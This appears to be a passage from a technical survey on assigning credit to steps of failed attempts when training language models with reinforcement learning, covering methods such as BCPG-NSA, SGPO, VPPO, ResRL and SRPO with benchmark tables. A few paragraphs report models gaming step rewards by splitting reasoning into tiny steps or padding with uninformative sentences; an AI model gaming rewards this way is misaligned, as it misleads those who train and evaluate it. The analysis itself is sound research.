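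The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. When Yang, He and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with a Qwen model and a Llama model, the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. In choosing the best of 64 solutions, a PRM trained on a judge's labels scored 78.6%, against 76.0% for one trained on continuation labels for the same solutions.

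Larger changes are easier to measure. Xiong, Liu and colleagues compare the chance of success at each point with the chance at the start of the attempt, instead of at the step before. They mark the first step at which it has clearly fallen more than 30% below its starting value. Earlier steps that are clearly above this threshold count as acceptable, and steps after the marked one get no label, because their low chance of success may result from the earlier mistake. They use the labels to train a small add-on that rejects bad steps while the model is writing, so their results don't show how to weight stored attempts. But one control experiment is relevant to the propagation rule. When every step below the threshold counted as bad, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1%, so blaming each later step for an earlier mistake was harmful in that setting.

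### True steps and useful steps

A judge checks whether a step is true, while continuations measure whether it is useful, and the two results often differ. In the counting problem, 999 = 27 × 37 is true but doesn't help count the integers divisible by neither 2 nor 5. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators labelled correctness and usefulness separately, and 27% of the sections in an average solution were redundant. They also found that about two thirds of the passages in which a model re-examined its work did not lead to the right answer.

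A false step can also do little harm. In the multiples-of-7 attempt, the total of 299 in step 2 led the model to add the numbers one at a time, which gave 2107. If the model usually checks its work this way and then keeps the result of the check, its chance of success is still high after step 2. Continuations would show a small drop in that chance at step 2 and a much larger one at step 6, where the model abandoned the right answer, whereas a judge scores both steps 0.

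Some researchers have begun to separate these questions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has its judge mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) trains a PRM that checks a step for errors, then uses the result to estimate whether the step leads towards the answer. Zhang warns against treating plausibility, predictive value and causal contribution as the same kind of credit, and regards PRMs and judges as proxies unless someone has checked them against continuations or interventions.

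Usefulness is a better target than truth for raising the average reward. With fresh attempts, weighting each step by its exact value would give the same average update as weighting the whole attempt by its advantage, but with less noise. Labels based on truth do not guarantee this. They could protect steps that are true but pointless, and with a negative β they would reward those steps, which might teach the model to pad its solutions.

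When the store of attempts is fixed, labelling steps by whether they are true has one practical advantage over labelling them by value. A step's value depends on what the current model would do next, so it changes during training. Once the model learns to rely on its checks, an arithmetic slip reduces the chance of a correct answer by less than it did when the store was labelled. To keep the values accurate, the trainer would have to sample new continuations during training. The sum of the multiples of 7 is 2107 however the model changes, so that step has to be judged correctly only once.

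## Giving correct steps their own weight

Once the steps of an incorrect attempt have labels, a trainer can give the correct ones a different weight. Yang and colleagues do this with an offline method, Behavior Constrained Policy Gradient with Negative Sample Augmentation (BCPG-NSA), which multiplies the penalty on correct steps by a factor β.

### The objective term by term

For $K$ stored attempts at a problem, BCPG-NSA maximises

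$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\sum_t \beta_{i,t}\,(r_i-\bar r)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}) \;-\; \frac{\tau}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The advantage $r_i-\bar r$ uses the mean reward as its baseline. The factor $\beta_{i,t}$ equals the mining coefficient β for tokens in the correct steps of incorrect attempts, and 1 for all other tokens. The squared term keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting model, which also generated the attempts. Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ keeps long attempts from dominating the update.

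Taking the gradient gives each token the weight

$$\beta_{i,t}\,(r_i-\bar r) - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

before the division by length. With β = 1, this has the same form as the update that Kimi k1.5 used. Yang and colleagues call that version BCPG and use it as the main comparison.

Suppose 25 of 32 attempts at a problem are correct, so the mean reward is 0.78. At the start of training the log-ratio is zero, and the weights depend only on β.

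| Tokens | β = 1 (BCPG) | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Correct steps in incorrect attempts | −0.78 | −0.39 | 0 | +0.39 |
| Wrong steps in incorrect attempts | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.78 |

A strongly negative β can make the model imitate a correct step from a failed attempt more strongly than any token of a successful one. At β = −0.5, this happens whenever the success rate is above two thirds. In the store that Yang and colleagues used, 78% of all attempts were correct.

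BCPG-NSA also does not address wrong steps in correct attempts, only correct steps in incorrect ones. In a sample of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct and 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong.

Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.001. Even this small value has an effect, because it multiplies the log-ratio of a whole attempt, which adds up over thousands of tokens. A weight of −0.78 reaches zero when the attempt's log-probability has fallen by about 780. Incorrect attempts in the store averaged about 7,900 tokens, so this is a fall of roughly 9% in each token's probability. With β = 0.5, the weight on correct steps reaches zero after about half that drop in log-probability. Beyond that point, training raises the probability of the correct steps again while still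 lowering that of the errors. The pull also gives the policy a stable point, which a mean baseline alone does not guarantee on stored data.

### Results on one fixed store

The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. It made 32 attempts at every problem, each up to 22,000 tokens long. Yang and colleagues then removed the problems on which all 32 attempts had the same result. This left 2,069 mathematics problems and 66,208 attempts, of which 14,896 were incorrect. They trained the model on this dataset with six methods and averaged the scores over 40 runs on AIME and 10 on the other tests. LiveCodeBench tests whether the gains carry over to programming.

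| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.58 | 49.58 | 91.80 | 52.40 | 66.09 |
| RFT | 62.92 | 50.75 | 92.20 | 52.69 | 64.64 |
| DPO | 69.83 | 49.00 | 92.88 | 51.61 | 65.83 |
| GRPO, offline | 70.50 | 50.90 | 92.08 | 52.97 | 66.61 |
| TOPR | 69.75 | 52.67 | 93.12 | 52.90 | 67.11 |
| BCPG | 70.50 | 52.00 | 93.98 | 53.26 | 67.44 |
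| BCPG-NSA, β = 0.5 | 72.17 | 54.42 | 93.36 | 53.84 | 68.45 |

Separate weights for correct steps added one point to BCPG's average. The gain was largest on AIME 2025, while the MATH500 score fell by 0.6 points. BCPG-NSA was also the only method that clearly beat the starting model on AIME 2024.

RFT lowered the AIME 2024 score from 70.58 to 62.92. Yang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek had already trained the model on R1's better solutions to many of the same problems, and that RFT replaced these with poorer ones. On the other three tests, RFT slightly raised the starting model's scores.

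The comparison with RFT is also uneven. RFT used a peak learning rate three times that of the other methods and batches of 64 attempts instead of 512. It made about 4,800 updates in six passes over the correct attempts, while BCPG made about 1,000 in eight passes over all attempts. More and larger updates on the same texts make overfitting more likely.

TOPR's result supports this suspicion. On attempts this long, TOPR should soon behave much like RFT, but it used the gentler settings and scored 69.75 on AIME 2024, less than a point below the starting model. Much of RFT's fall may come from its training settings, so the table is only weak evidence that discarding failures is itself harmful.

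With β at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, AIME scores rose steadily over repeated passes through the stored data. Yang and colleagues then ran a second round, in which the trained models wrote 32 new attempts at each of 1,000 harder problems. BCPG's average on the two AIME tests rose from 61.25 to 62.42, and BCPG-NSA's from 63.30 to 63.88. BCPG still scored lower after two rounds than BCPG-NSA had after one, but the gap between the two methods shrank from 2.1 points to 1.5.

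### Accurate labels or weaker penalties

The gains from step weights are small compared with the noise. With 40 runs on 30 problems, random sampling of the answers can give an AIME score a standard error of up to 1.4 points, and the table has no error bars. The gains are more credible because Yang and colleagues repeated the training with two other sets of labels, and both resulting models also beat BCPG.

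A harder problem is that the step weights both spare correct steps and reduce the total penalty. Halving the penalty on the 22% of tokens labelled correct by consensus lowers the total negative weight by about 11%, and the negative-to-positive ratio from 1 to about 0.89. Arnal and colleagues stabilised training on old attempts with this kind of reduction, without using step labels.

A simple control would separate the two effects by applying β = 0.5 to the same number of tokens, chosen at random from the incorrect attempts. This would reduce the total penalty by the same amount without using any information about correctness. Yang and colleagues report no such run, so it is unclear from their experiment whether the gain comes from accurate labels.

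The comparison between labellers doesn't answer the question. The next table lists the AIME scores alongside the reduction in total penalty, calculated from the published token counts.

| Source of labels | Tokens marked correct | Reduction in total penalty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BCPG) | 0% | 0% | 70.50 | 52.00 | 61.25 |
| Judge and PRM agree | 22% | 11% | 72.17 | 54.42 | 63.30 |
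| PRM alone | 32% | 16% | 70.58 | 55.58 | 63.08 |
| Judge alone | 55% | 28% | 72.17 | 53.33 | 62.75 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the consensus labels' lead to their stricter standard. But those labels also reduce the penalty least, so a modest reduction may work better than a large one. The two labellers agreed only slightly more often than chance, yet the scores for all three sets of labels differ by at most 0.6 points. If the labels' accuracy explained most of the gain, such different labels would more likely have produced different results.

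The experiment with β has the same ambiguity. As Yang and colleagues lowered β from 1 towards −1, the average AIME score first rose and then fell, and it was still above BCPG's at −0.5, where the negative-to-positive ratio is about 0.7. The peak could reflect the best balance between credit and blame for individual steps, or just the best total penalty.

Deng and colleagues ran a random-token control with fresh attempts and found that the choice of tokens mattered. But they based that choice on the tokens' influence on correct attempts, not on whether the reasoning was sound.

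### Problems on which every attempt fails

BCPG-NSA has the least effect on the problems a model most often gets wrong. If only 2 of 32 attempts are correct, the penalty is −0.06, and β = 0.5 halves it to −0.03. If none is correct, the advantages are zero and β changes nothing, but Yang and colleagues had already removed these problems.

Groups with no correct attempt can make up a large part of the data. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a group of 16 attempts per problem. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct attempt at the start of training, and about 35% still contained none at the end.

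A problem with only failed attempts may still be solved later if the model keeps making new ones. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems that stay unsolved for many updates and then abruptly become solvable. This doesn't happen often, though. In *POPE* (2026), plain reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on only about 6% of a set of hard problems. A fixed set of attempts can't gain a later success, so any signal has to come from differences between the failures.

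Scoring a step by whether continuations from it succeed gives no signal on problems the model never solves, because the continuations fail too. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested two such methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. Neither received any reward, even after training about five times as long as the simpler methods. A judge that checks whether each step is correct can still distinguish an almost correct attempt from one that goes wrong immediately.

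Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use a judge in this way. Their method, SGPO, gives the judge a reference solution and asks it to find the first error in each incorrect attempt. If $f$ is the fraction of the attempt before that error, the reward is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-a(f-m)}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

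The slope $a$ and midpoint $m$ reduce the influence of attempts that fail early. (The paper lists the two values in an order that would put the midpoint at 10, which no fraction can reach, so presumably $a$ is 10 and $m$ is 0.5.)

If four attempts at a problem all fail, with first errors after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the text, SGPO gives them rewards of 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. The mean is 0.5, so their advantages are −0.45, −0.23, +0.23 and +0.45. SGPO then makes the whole fourth attempt more likely, including its mistake. It ranks failures against one another, whereas BCPG-NSA separates the good and bad parts of a single failure.

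In the offline experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each wrote six attempts at each problem in LIMO, a small set of carefully chosen mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues kept only the problems where all six attempts failed, graded those attempts with the judge and trained the models on them for three passes. For comparison, they trained the same models on correct attempts only. The test scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

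| Training data | 14B, tests | 14B, LIMO | 32B, tests | 32B, LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 31.7 | 52.7 | 34.6 |
| Failed groups, graded by the judge | 50.0 | 30.1 | 54.8 | 36.5 |
| Correct attempts only | 49.5 | 38.7 | 54.2 | 41.9 |

On the tests, training on the graded failures helped slightly more than training on the correct attempts. Most of the gain came from two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 and the 40-problem AMC23, so it amounts to only a few more problems solved. On LIMO itself, imitation raised accuracy by about seven points, while the graded failures lowered it for one model and raised it by less than two points for the other. The models trained on failures therefore don't seem to have learned to solve many of the problems they had failed. They may have improved more generally, for example by writing longer correct openings. Training with the judge's grades shuffled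 among the attempts would help show whether the grades mattered.

In online training, Chen and colleagues used the judge only on failed groups and only during the first 3 of 12 passes over the problems. On five models, SGPO's average over nine benchmarks was 0.7 to 2.5 points above GRPO's. The 2.5-point gain came from the best of several judges, and repeated runs with two other judges gave an advantage of about one point. With 16 attempts at each of 209 problems, the SGPO model solved ten that the GRPO model missed, and the reverse happened once.

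The length limit may explain part of this benefit. Training cut attempts off at 8,192 tokens, and the stronger models averaged about 6,000, so many of their failures were sound reasoning that ran out of space. Chen and colleagues say that SGPO helps most with truncated attempts and isolated errors. It helps less when attempts go wrong early.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on other models and added VPPO, a method that treats the steps before an attempt's first error separately from the rest. VPPO uses a PRM only to find that error. In 3,000 incorrect attempts, the opening before the error averaged 34% of the steps. VPPO gives tokens in the opening a reward of 0.5 and the rest 0, then subtracts the group's mean. If all attempts fail and each has an opening of 34%, the mean is 0.17, so the openings get +0.33 and everything after them gets −0.17.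 Unlike SGPO, VPPO does not reward the error. The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, with fresh attempts.

| Model | GRPO | PRM scores averaged over the attempt | SGPO's reward | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct answers | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

SGPO's reward did worse than plain GRPO on the two base models and about as well on the third, an instruction-tuned model. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models make more informative mistakes. VPPO beat both methods that combine step scores into one number per attempt. That is better evidence for weighting steps separately than BCPG-NSA's results, although VPPO also changes the total penalty.

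### Using failed groups without a step judge

Feng and colleagues avoid a judge by using the model's own confidence. Their method, LENS, penalises an incorrect attempt more when the model gave it a higher probability, measured as the geometric mean over its tokens. If $\bar\pi$ is this mean and $\bar\pi_{\max}$ is the highest value in a failed group, the penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{\bar\pi}{2\bar\pi_{\max}-\bar\pi}$$

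For attempts with means of 0.9 and 0.6, this gives 1 and 0.5. After the method subtracts the group's average, the confident attempt becomes less likely and the other more likely. Nothing indicates that the less confident attempt contains better reasoning, so the method mainly encourages the model to try something else. On MATH, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 54.1% to 56.6%, and pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%. In an experiment with different training data, using only the failed groups gave 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for GRPO and 58.6% for the full method.

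*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses even less information. It adds an imaginary correct attempt to every group when calculating the mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight failures, every attempt then gets the same penalty of roughly a third, whether it is a near miss or gibberish. NGRPO scored higher than GRPO over the whole range of pass@k, but most of the improvement came from its changes to mixed groups and to clipping. Learning from failed groups supplied about a quarter of the total gain on AIME 2025 and a third on AMC23.

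Both methods trained on fresh attempts, and NGRPO looks risky on a fixed dataset. When every attempt in a group fails, there is no correct attempt to balance the penalties, so only clipping or a pull towards the starting model would keep their effect from growing without limit. LENS is less at risk because its positive and negative weights within a failed group sum to zero. On fixed data, however, weights that sum to zero are only at the boundary between stable and unstable training.

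### What partial credit costs

For BCPG-NSA, the judge and the PRM both had to read the same 118 million tokens, a quarter of the 470 million in the store. Reading tokens is faster than writing them, but the judge also wrote a reason for each label. Yang and colleagues don't test whether spending the same money on new attempts would have helped more. Smaller judges and narrower tasks need less computation. Liu and colleagues report that the PRM made each training step about 10% slower, and Chen and colleagues report that SGPO added at most 2.5% to the total run time. An offline trainer can produce the labels once and reuse them on every pass and with every value of β.

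Partial credit can also keep a model from finding the full solution. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that outputs with a middling reward can attract probability and stall training near them. In the simplest version of their model, the push on an output's logit is its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model gives a half-right answer 30% of the time and a fully correct one 1% of the time. If half-right answers earn 0.5, the mean reward is 0.16, and the pushes are

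$$0.30 \times (0.5-0.16) \approx 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\times(1-0.16)\approx 0.008$$

The half-right answer gains twelve times as fast. Without partial credit, its push is slightly negative, and only the correct answer gains.

Shang and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, whereas rewarding only full success let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Partial credit is most useful when full success is so rare that it never appears in training. SGPO's online version is consistent with this, since it grades failures only when the whole group has failed and stops after the third pass.

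*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses its minimum baseline to stop any failed attempt from getting a positive advantage. With a minimum of 1, the four failures in the SGPO example would get −0.95, −0.73, −0.27 and −0.05, so their order stays the same. Garg and colleagues trained models to grade mathematics and programming answers, and the models generalised better to the subject outside their training with this baseline than with GRPO's. In a fixed store, however, the baseline would again leave failed groups with penalties and nothing to balance them.

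SGPO and VPPO stop giving credit at the first error. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) does the same with the parts of a problem, so solving parts one, two and four earns credit for only the first two. This prevents a model from collecting rewards for later steps without doing the earlier ones. But the attempt to add up the multiples of 7 made its first error in step 2 of 15, so SGPO would give it a reward of about 0.01, even though it later found the right total twice. BCPG-NSA can reward that recovery, but it can also reward correct steps that don't help solve the problem. As a compromise, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards an attempt for reaching intermediate results taken from reference solutions, and gives an attempt that reaches a later result full credit for any earlier ones which that result made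 unnecessary.

Rewarding individual steps can make answers longer. Liu and colleagues first rewarded everything the model wrote before its first error. The model learned to split its reasoning into many small steps, so more of its text came before the error and earned the reward. They reduced the effect by not rewarding the last part of the text before the error. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that a model similarly wrote correct sentences that added no information, and counters this by penalising sentences that closely resemble earlier ones.

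A fixed store limits this kind of exploitation, because the labeller never grades the model's new habits and so can't reward them further. The model can still imitate padding already in the stored attempts, and this risk is greatest when β is negative. With β = 0.5, a redundant check in a failed attempt still gets a penalty at first, but a smaller one.

Labelling mistakes also do the most harm when β is negative, because training then reinforces a step wrongly marked correct, rather than just penalising it less. In SGPO, if the judge misplaces one error, the weight of the entire attempt changes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. If three of four failed attempts tie and the judge places the error slightly later in the fourth, the fourth gets a weight of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, however small the difference. Chen and colleagues reduced this noise by taking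 a majority vote over four judgements, which raised the average score from 64.6 to 65.2.

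## Selecting tokens and restarting without an outside judge

Some methods use partly correct attempts without step labels from a judge or a process reward model. Some of these use the model's internal signals to choose which tokens of an incorrect attempt to penalise. Others keep the beginning of the attempt and restart from there.

### Penalising only the uncertain tokens

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train agents with a single attempt per problem. The baseline is the mean reward of the whole batch, which covers many problems. GRPO avoids penalising some steps shared by several attempts at a problem, because of the cancellation that Cheng and colleagues found. That cancellation can't happen with one attempt per problem, so Hu and colleagues tested an optional filter that removes part of each penalty.

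The filter ranks the $T$ tokens of a failed attempt by the entropy of the model's prediction at each position. It then keeps the penalty on the fraction $q$ with the highest entropy:

$$w_t = \begin{cases} A/T & \text{if the attempt succeeded, or if token } t \text{ ranks among the top } \lceil qT \rceil\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the attempt's advantage. In a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens with $q = 0.2$, only the 2,000 most uncertain positions keep the penalty.

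The rule assumes that attempts go wrong where the model is unsure. Hu and colleagues checked this on Qwen3.5-4B's failed attempts at command-line tasks, in which the passages that caused the failure were marked. Of the marked passages, 72% were above the 80th percentile of entropy within their attempt, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length.

That result shows that the filter keeps most of the mistakes, but most of the tokens it keeps could still be correct. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tokens are errors. The top 2,000 would then include about 72 of them and more than 1,900 correct tokens. The filter also misses errors at positions where the model put most of its probability on one token. In the attempt to add up the multiples of 7, the model wrote 299 for 105 + 196. If it gave 301 a probability close to 1 and sampled the wrong digit by chance, the entropy there was low, and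 the filter would leave the error unpenalised.

The next table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks, and the best average that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached on three benchmarks with a Python tool.

| Failed tokens penalised | Maths, 1,000 updates | Maths, 2,000 updates | Maths, 4,000 updates | Tool use, best score | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
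| 100% | 36.0 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 36.0 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 37.0 | 36.8 | – | 32.2 | 0.03 |
| 0% | – | – | – | 13.1 | 0.00 |

Sparing a tenth of the tokens raised the score by 2.4 points with the tool and made no lasting difference without it. The gain is hard to explain, because the tokens with the lowest entropy usually have probabilities close to one and barely contribute to the update. Improbable tokens at confident positions are an exception. They have large gradients, so sparing them might matter. The gain could also be noise, since each tool-use score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run.

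The effect is clearer in the bottom rows, where the filter removed most or all of the penalties and the model practically stopped calling the tool. The last row is equivalent to discarding failures, so in this setting discarding does real damage even with recent attempts. The 20% row doesn't show that entropy is a bad guide, because the filter reduces the total penalty as well as changing which tokens receive it, and Hu and colleagues report no run that spared random tokens. They left the filter out of their main recipe.

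### Sparing what correct attempts share

*ResRL*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses correct attempts at the same problem as the guide. It reduces the penalty on a token in proportion to how much its hidden state resembles the hidden states in those correct attempts. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state at each token from the model's next-to-last layer, normalise it, and subtract the mean state of the correct attempts. Call the result $x$.
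2. Find the 64 directions along which the correct attempts' states vary most. Together these span a subspace $S$.
3. For each token of an incorrect attempt, measure how much of $x$ lies outside that subspace, $R = \lVert x - P_S x\rVert^2/d$, where $P_S$ projects onto $S$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions.
4. Convert $R$ into a weight $\omega$ between a floor $\xi$ and 1, and multiply the penalty by it:

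$$\omega = \xi + (1-\xi)\,\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{R - q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The two cut-offs are a low and a high quantile of $R$ within the group. With a floor of 0.2, a token halfway between them keeps 60% of its penalty. Because the cut-offs are relative to the group, some tokens in every group get close to the full penalty, even when the attempts are very similar. Correct attempts keep a tenth of their usual weight, as in W-REINFORCE.

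The aim is to prevent lazy likelihood displacement, where penalties hold back the correct attempts. For the model's output layer $W$, the interaction between two tokens' gradients splits into two factors,

$$G_1 \cdot G_2 = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)\,(x_1 \cdot x_2)$$

where $G$ is the gradient of a token's loss with respect to $W$, $x$ is the hidden state, and $\delta$ is the prediction error, the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the token actually written. *ResRL* proves that a large $R$ limits the size of the second factor. It leaves the first factor out and works with absolute values throughout, so it can't tell a harmful interaction from a helpful one.

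The counting problem shows why the sign of the product matters. The attempt that answered 202 wrote 999 − 499 − 199 and then subtracted 99 instead of adding it. Suppose a correct attempt has the same text up to that point, and the model gives plus and minus a probability of 0.5 each. The prediction errors for plus and minus are then $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, and their dot product is −0.5. Because the product is negative, penalising the minus makes the plus more likely, as training should. But the hidden states before the two attempts diverge are the same, so ResRL would treat this as a shared passage and reduce the penalty on the decisive mistake. The two attempts that counted by last digits have the opposite problem. No successful attempt resembles them, so their good idea would probably keep most of its penalty.

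ResRL still did better than the methods it builds on. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with fresh attempts.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | W-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

W-REINFORCE is the fair comparison because it gives correct attempts the same reduced weight. ResRL's gains over it are 1.1, 4.9 and 2.8 points (the paper's abstract reports the 4.9-point gain as a relative increase of 9.4%). The gains vary by benchmark. The 4B model gained almost ten points on AMC23 but scored 77.8 on MATH500, the same as before training. On programming contests, ResRL raised the 4B model's Codeforces rating to 1,470, compared with 1,341 for W-REINFORCE and 1,268 for GRPO.

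As with BCPG-NSA, part of the gain may come from penalising less. Correct attempts are given a tenth of their weight, so the penalties start out about ten times as heavy as the rewards, and every $\omega$ below 1 narrows this gap. Varying the number of directions gives some evidence that the selection matters, although it also changes the total penalty. Accuracy was best with 64 directions. With 8, the subspace was too small to cover what the attempts share. With 128 or more, it seemed to include the errors too, and training became unstable.

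Neither rule protects a model that trains on old attempts, because leaving out a token doesn't change the text that precedes later tokens. Hu and colleagues tested a related choice with attempts from slightly older versions of the model. One run dropped individual tokens whose probability had changed too much, and the other dropped whole attempts whose token probabilities had changed too much on average. With the token rule, accuracy on AMC23 peaked at 51.9% and fell to 26.3% by update 1,237. With the attempt rule, it was still 53.1% after 2,160 updates. The collapse resembles the one that Tian and colleagues traced to text following a token the model had almost stopped writing. An offline trainer who selects tokens would still need a rule for excluding whole attempts.

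### Cutting an attempt off at its worst step

The second family began with ways to find the step where an attempt goes wrong. An influential early example is *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024). Setlur, Garg and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on these, and collected eight incorrect attempts per problem from the fine-tuned models.

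For every step of an incorrect attempt, they sampled continuations and estimated the chance that at least one of five would succeed. They cut the attempt off after the first step with the lowest estimate, then used DPO to train the model to prefer a full correct solution to the shortened attempt. The best-of-five measure is lenient, since a step from which 30% of continuations succeed scores $1-0.7^5 = 83\%$. A step from which 2% succeed scores about 10%, so the cut tends to come where the model can rarely recover. The measure also reduces the noise in continuation-based values when success is fairly common.

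The model trained on these pairs matched supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. RFT, with up to four correct solutions per problem, matched supervised fine-tuning on twice as many. Pairing correct and incorrect attempts at random did no better than supervised fine-tuning, so the gain depended on how the pairs were built.

The factor of eight refers to the number of problems, so it does not mean that training takes an eighth of the computation. If a problem has eight incorrect attempts of ten steps each, and every step needs five continuations, that problem requires 400 continuations. The extra computation can be worthwhile when new problems are expensive.

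The theory behind the method also differs from most of Setlur and colleagues' experiments. They prove that DPO weights each step by its value when both solutions in a pair share the same beginning. The shared beginning has the same probability in both and cancels, leaving only the choice of next step. But in most of the experiments, the preferred solution was a separate one with its own beginning, so training still penalised the correct steps before the cut and exempted only the text after it.

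In a further experiment they applied the same procedure to correct attempts, a step with no equivalent in BCPG-NSA. One such attempt calculated how much more money a girl needed for a $100 wallet, but also doubled 100 to get 200, which the solution didn't need. Adding correct attempts, cut off at their weak steps, to the rejected texts lowered the error on MATH at every dataset size.

The quality of the estimates depends on the model that writes the continuations. Setlur and colleagues warn of a loop in which a pointless step appears in most successful continuations, gets a high value, and becomes even more common. On an artificial path-finding task, training on step-level failures helped a model that had been fine-tuned briefly, but not one that had memorised its training data.

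### Going back and sampling new endings

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, let the model look for its own mistake and then try again from just before it. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), works as follows for each problem:

1. The model samples a base group of four attempts, writing its reasoning as separate thoughts. One extra attempt that failed becomes the starting point for a second group.
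2. The same model reads the failed attempt and names its first wrong thought.
3. The method keeps everything before that thought and samples four new endings.
4. The verifier grades the endings, and each one gets an advantage relative to the other three. The shared beginning gets a weight of zero.

Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) replaces the second step with a random choice of thought.

SRPO would ideally keep the three counts from the attempt that answered 202 and rewrite the final calculation. If three of the new endings add back the 99 and one subtracts it again, the successes get +0.58 each and the failure gets −1.73. SRPO rewards or penalises only the part where the endings differ, not the counts, and the original failure never enters the loss.

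The theoretical argument is that random restarts rarely land somewhere useful. Samanta and colleagues calculate that if only 10% of the positions the model reaches offer a clearly better next step, an algorithm with a perfect guide to those positions needs a hundredth as many samples as random restarts and is guaranteed five times as much improvement per update. These figures compare guarantees for an idealised algorithm and leave out the less demanding queries needed to find the positions.

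Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems for two passes. Every method used roughly eight attempts per problem. SRPO scored best on seven of ten tests with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on six of ten with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The table shows results for four tests outside mathematics, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | Random restart | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
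| Qwen, StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen, common sense | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| OLMo, common sense | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

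These gains are large, but they appear in subjects the training did not cover. On new olympiad problems, Qwen scored 26.0 before training, 25.0 after GRPO and 25.5 after SRPO. Better credit for mathematical steps should improve mathematics first, so some of the improvement elsewhere may reflect a change in how the models answer questions. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points for OLMo's random restarts on common sense. For Qwen, random restarts achieved most of SRPO's gain over GRPO on the last three tests, which suggests that finding the error was not essential for that model, though it seems to have mattered much more for OLMo.

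On programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster, and random restarts did no better than GRPO. Training and evaluation used the same 383 problems with different unit tests, so the result concerns learning speed on problems the model had trained on.

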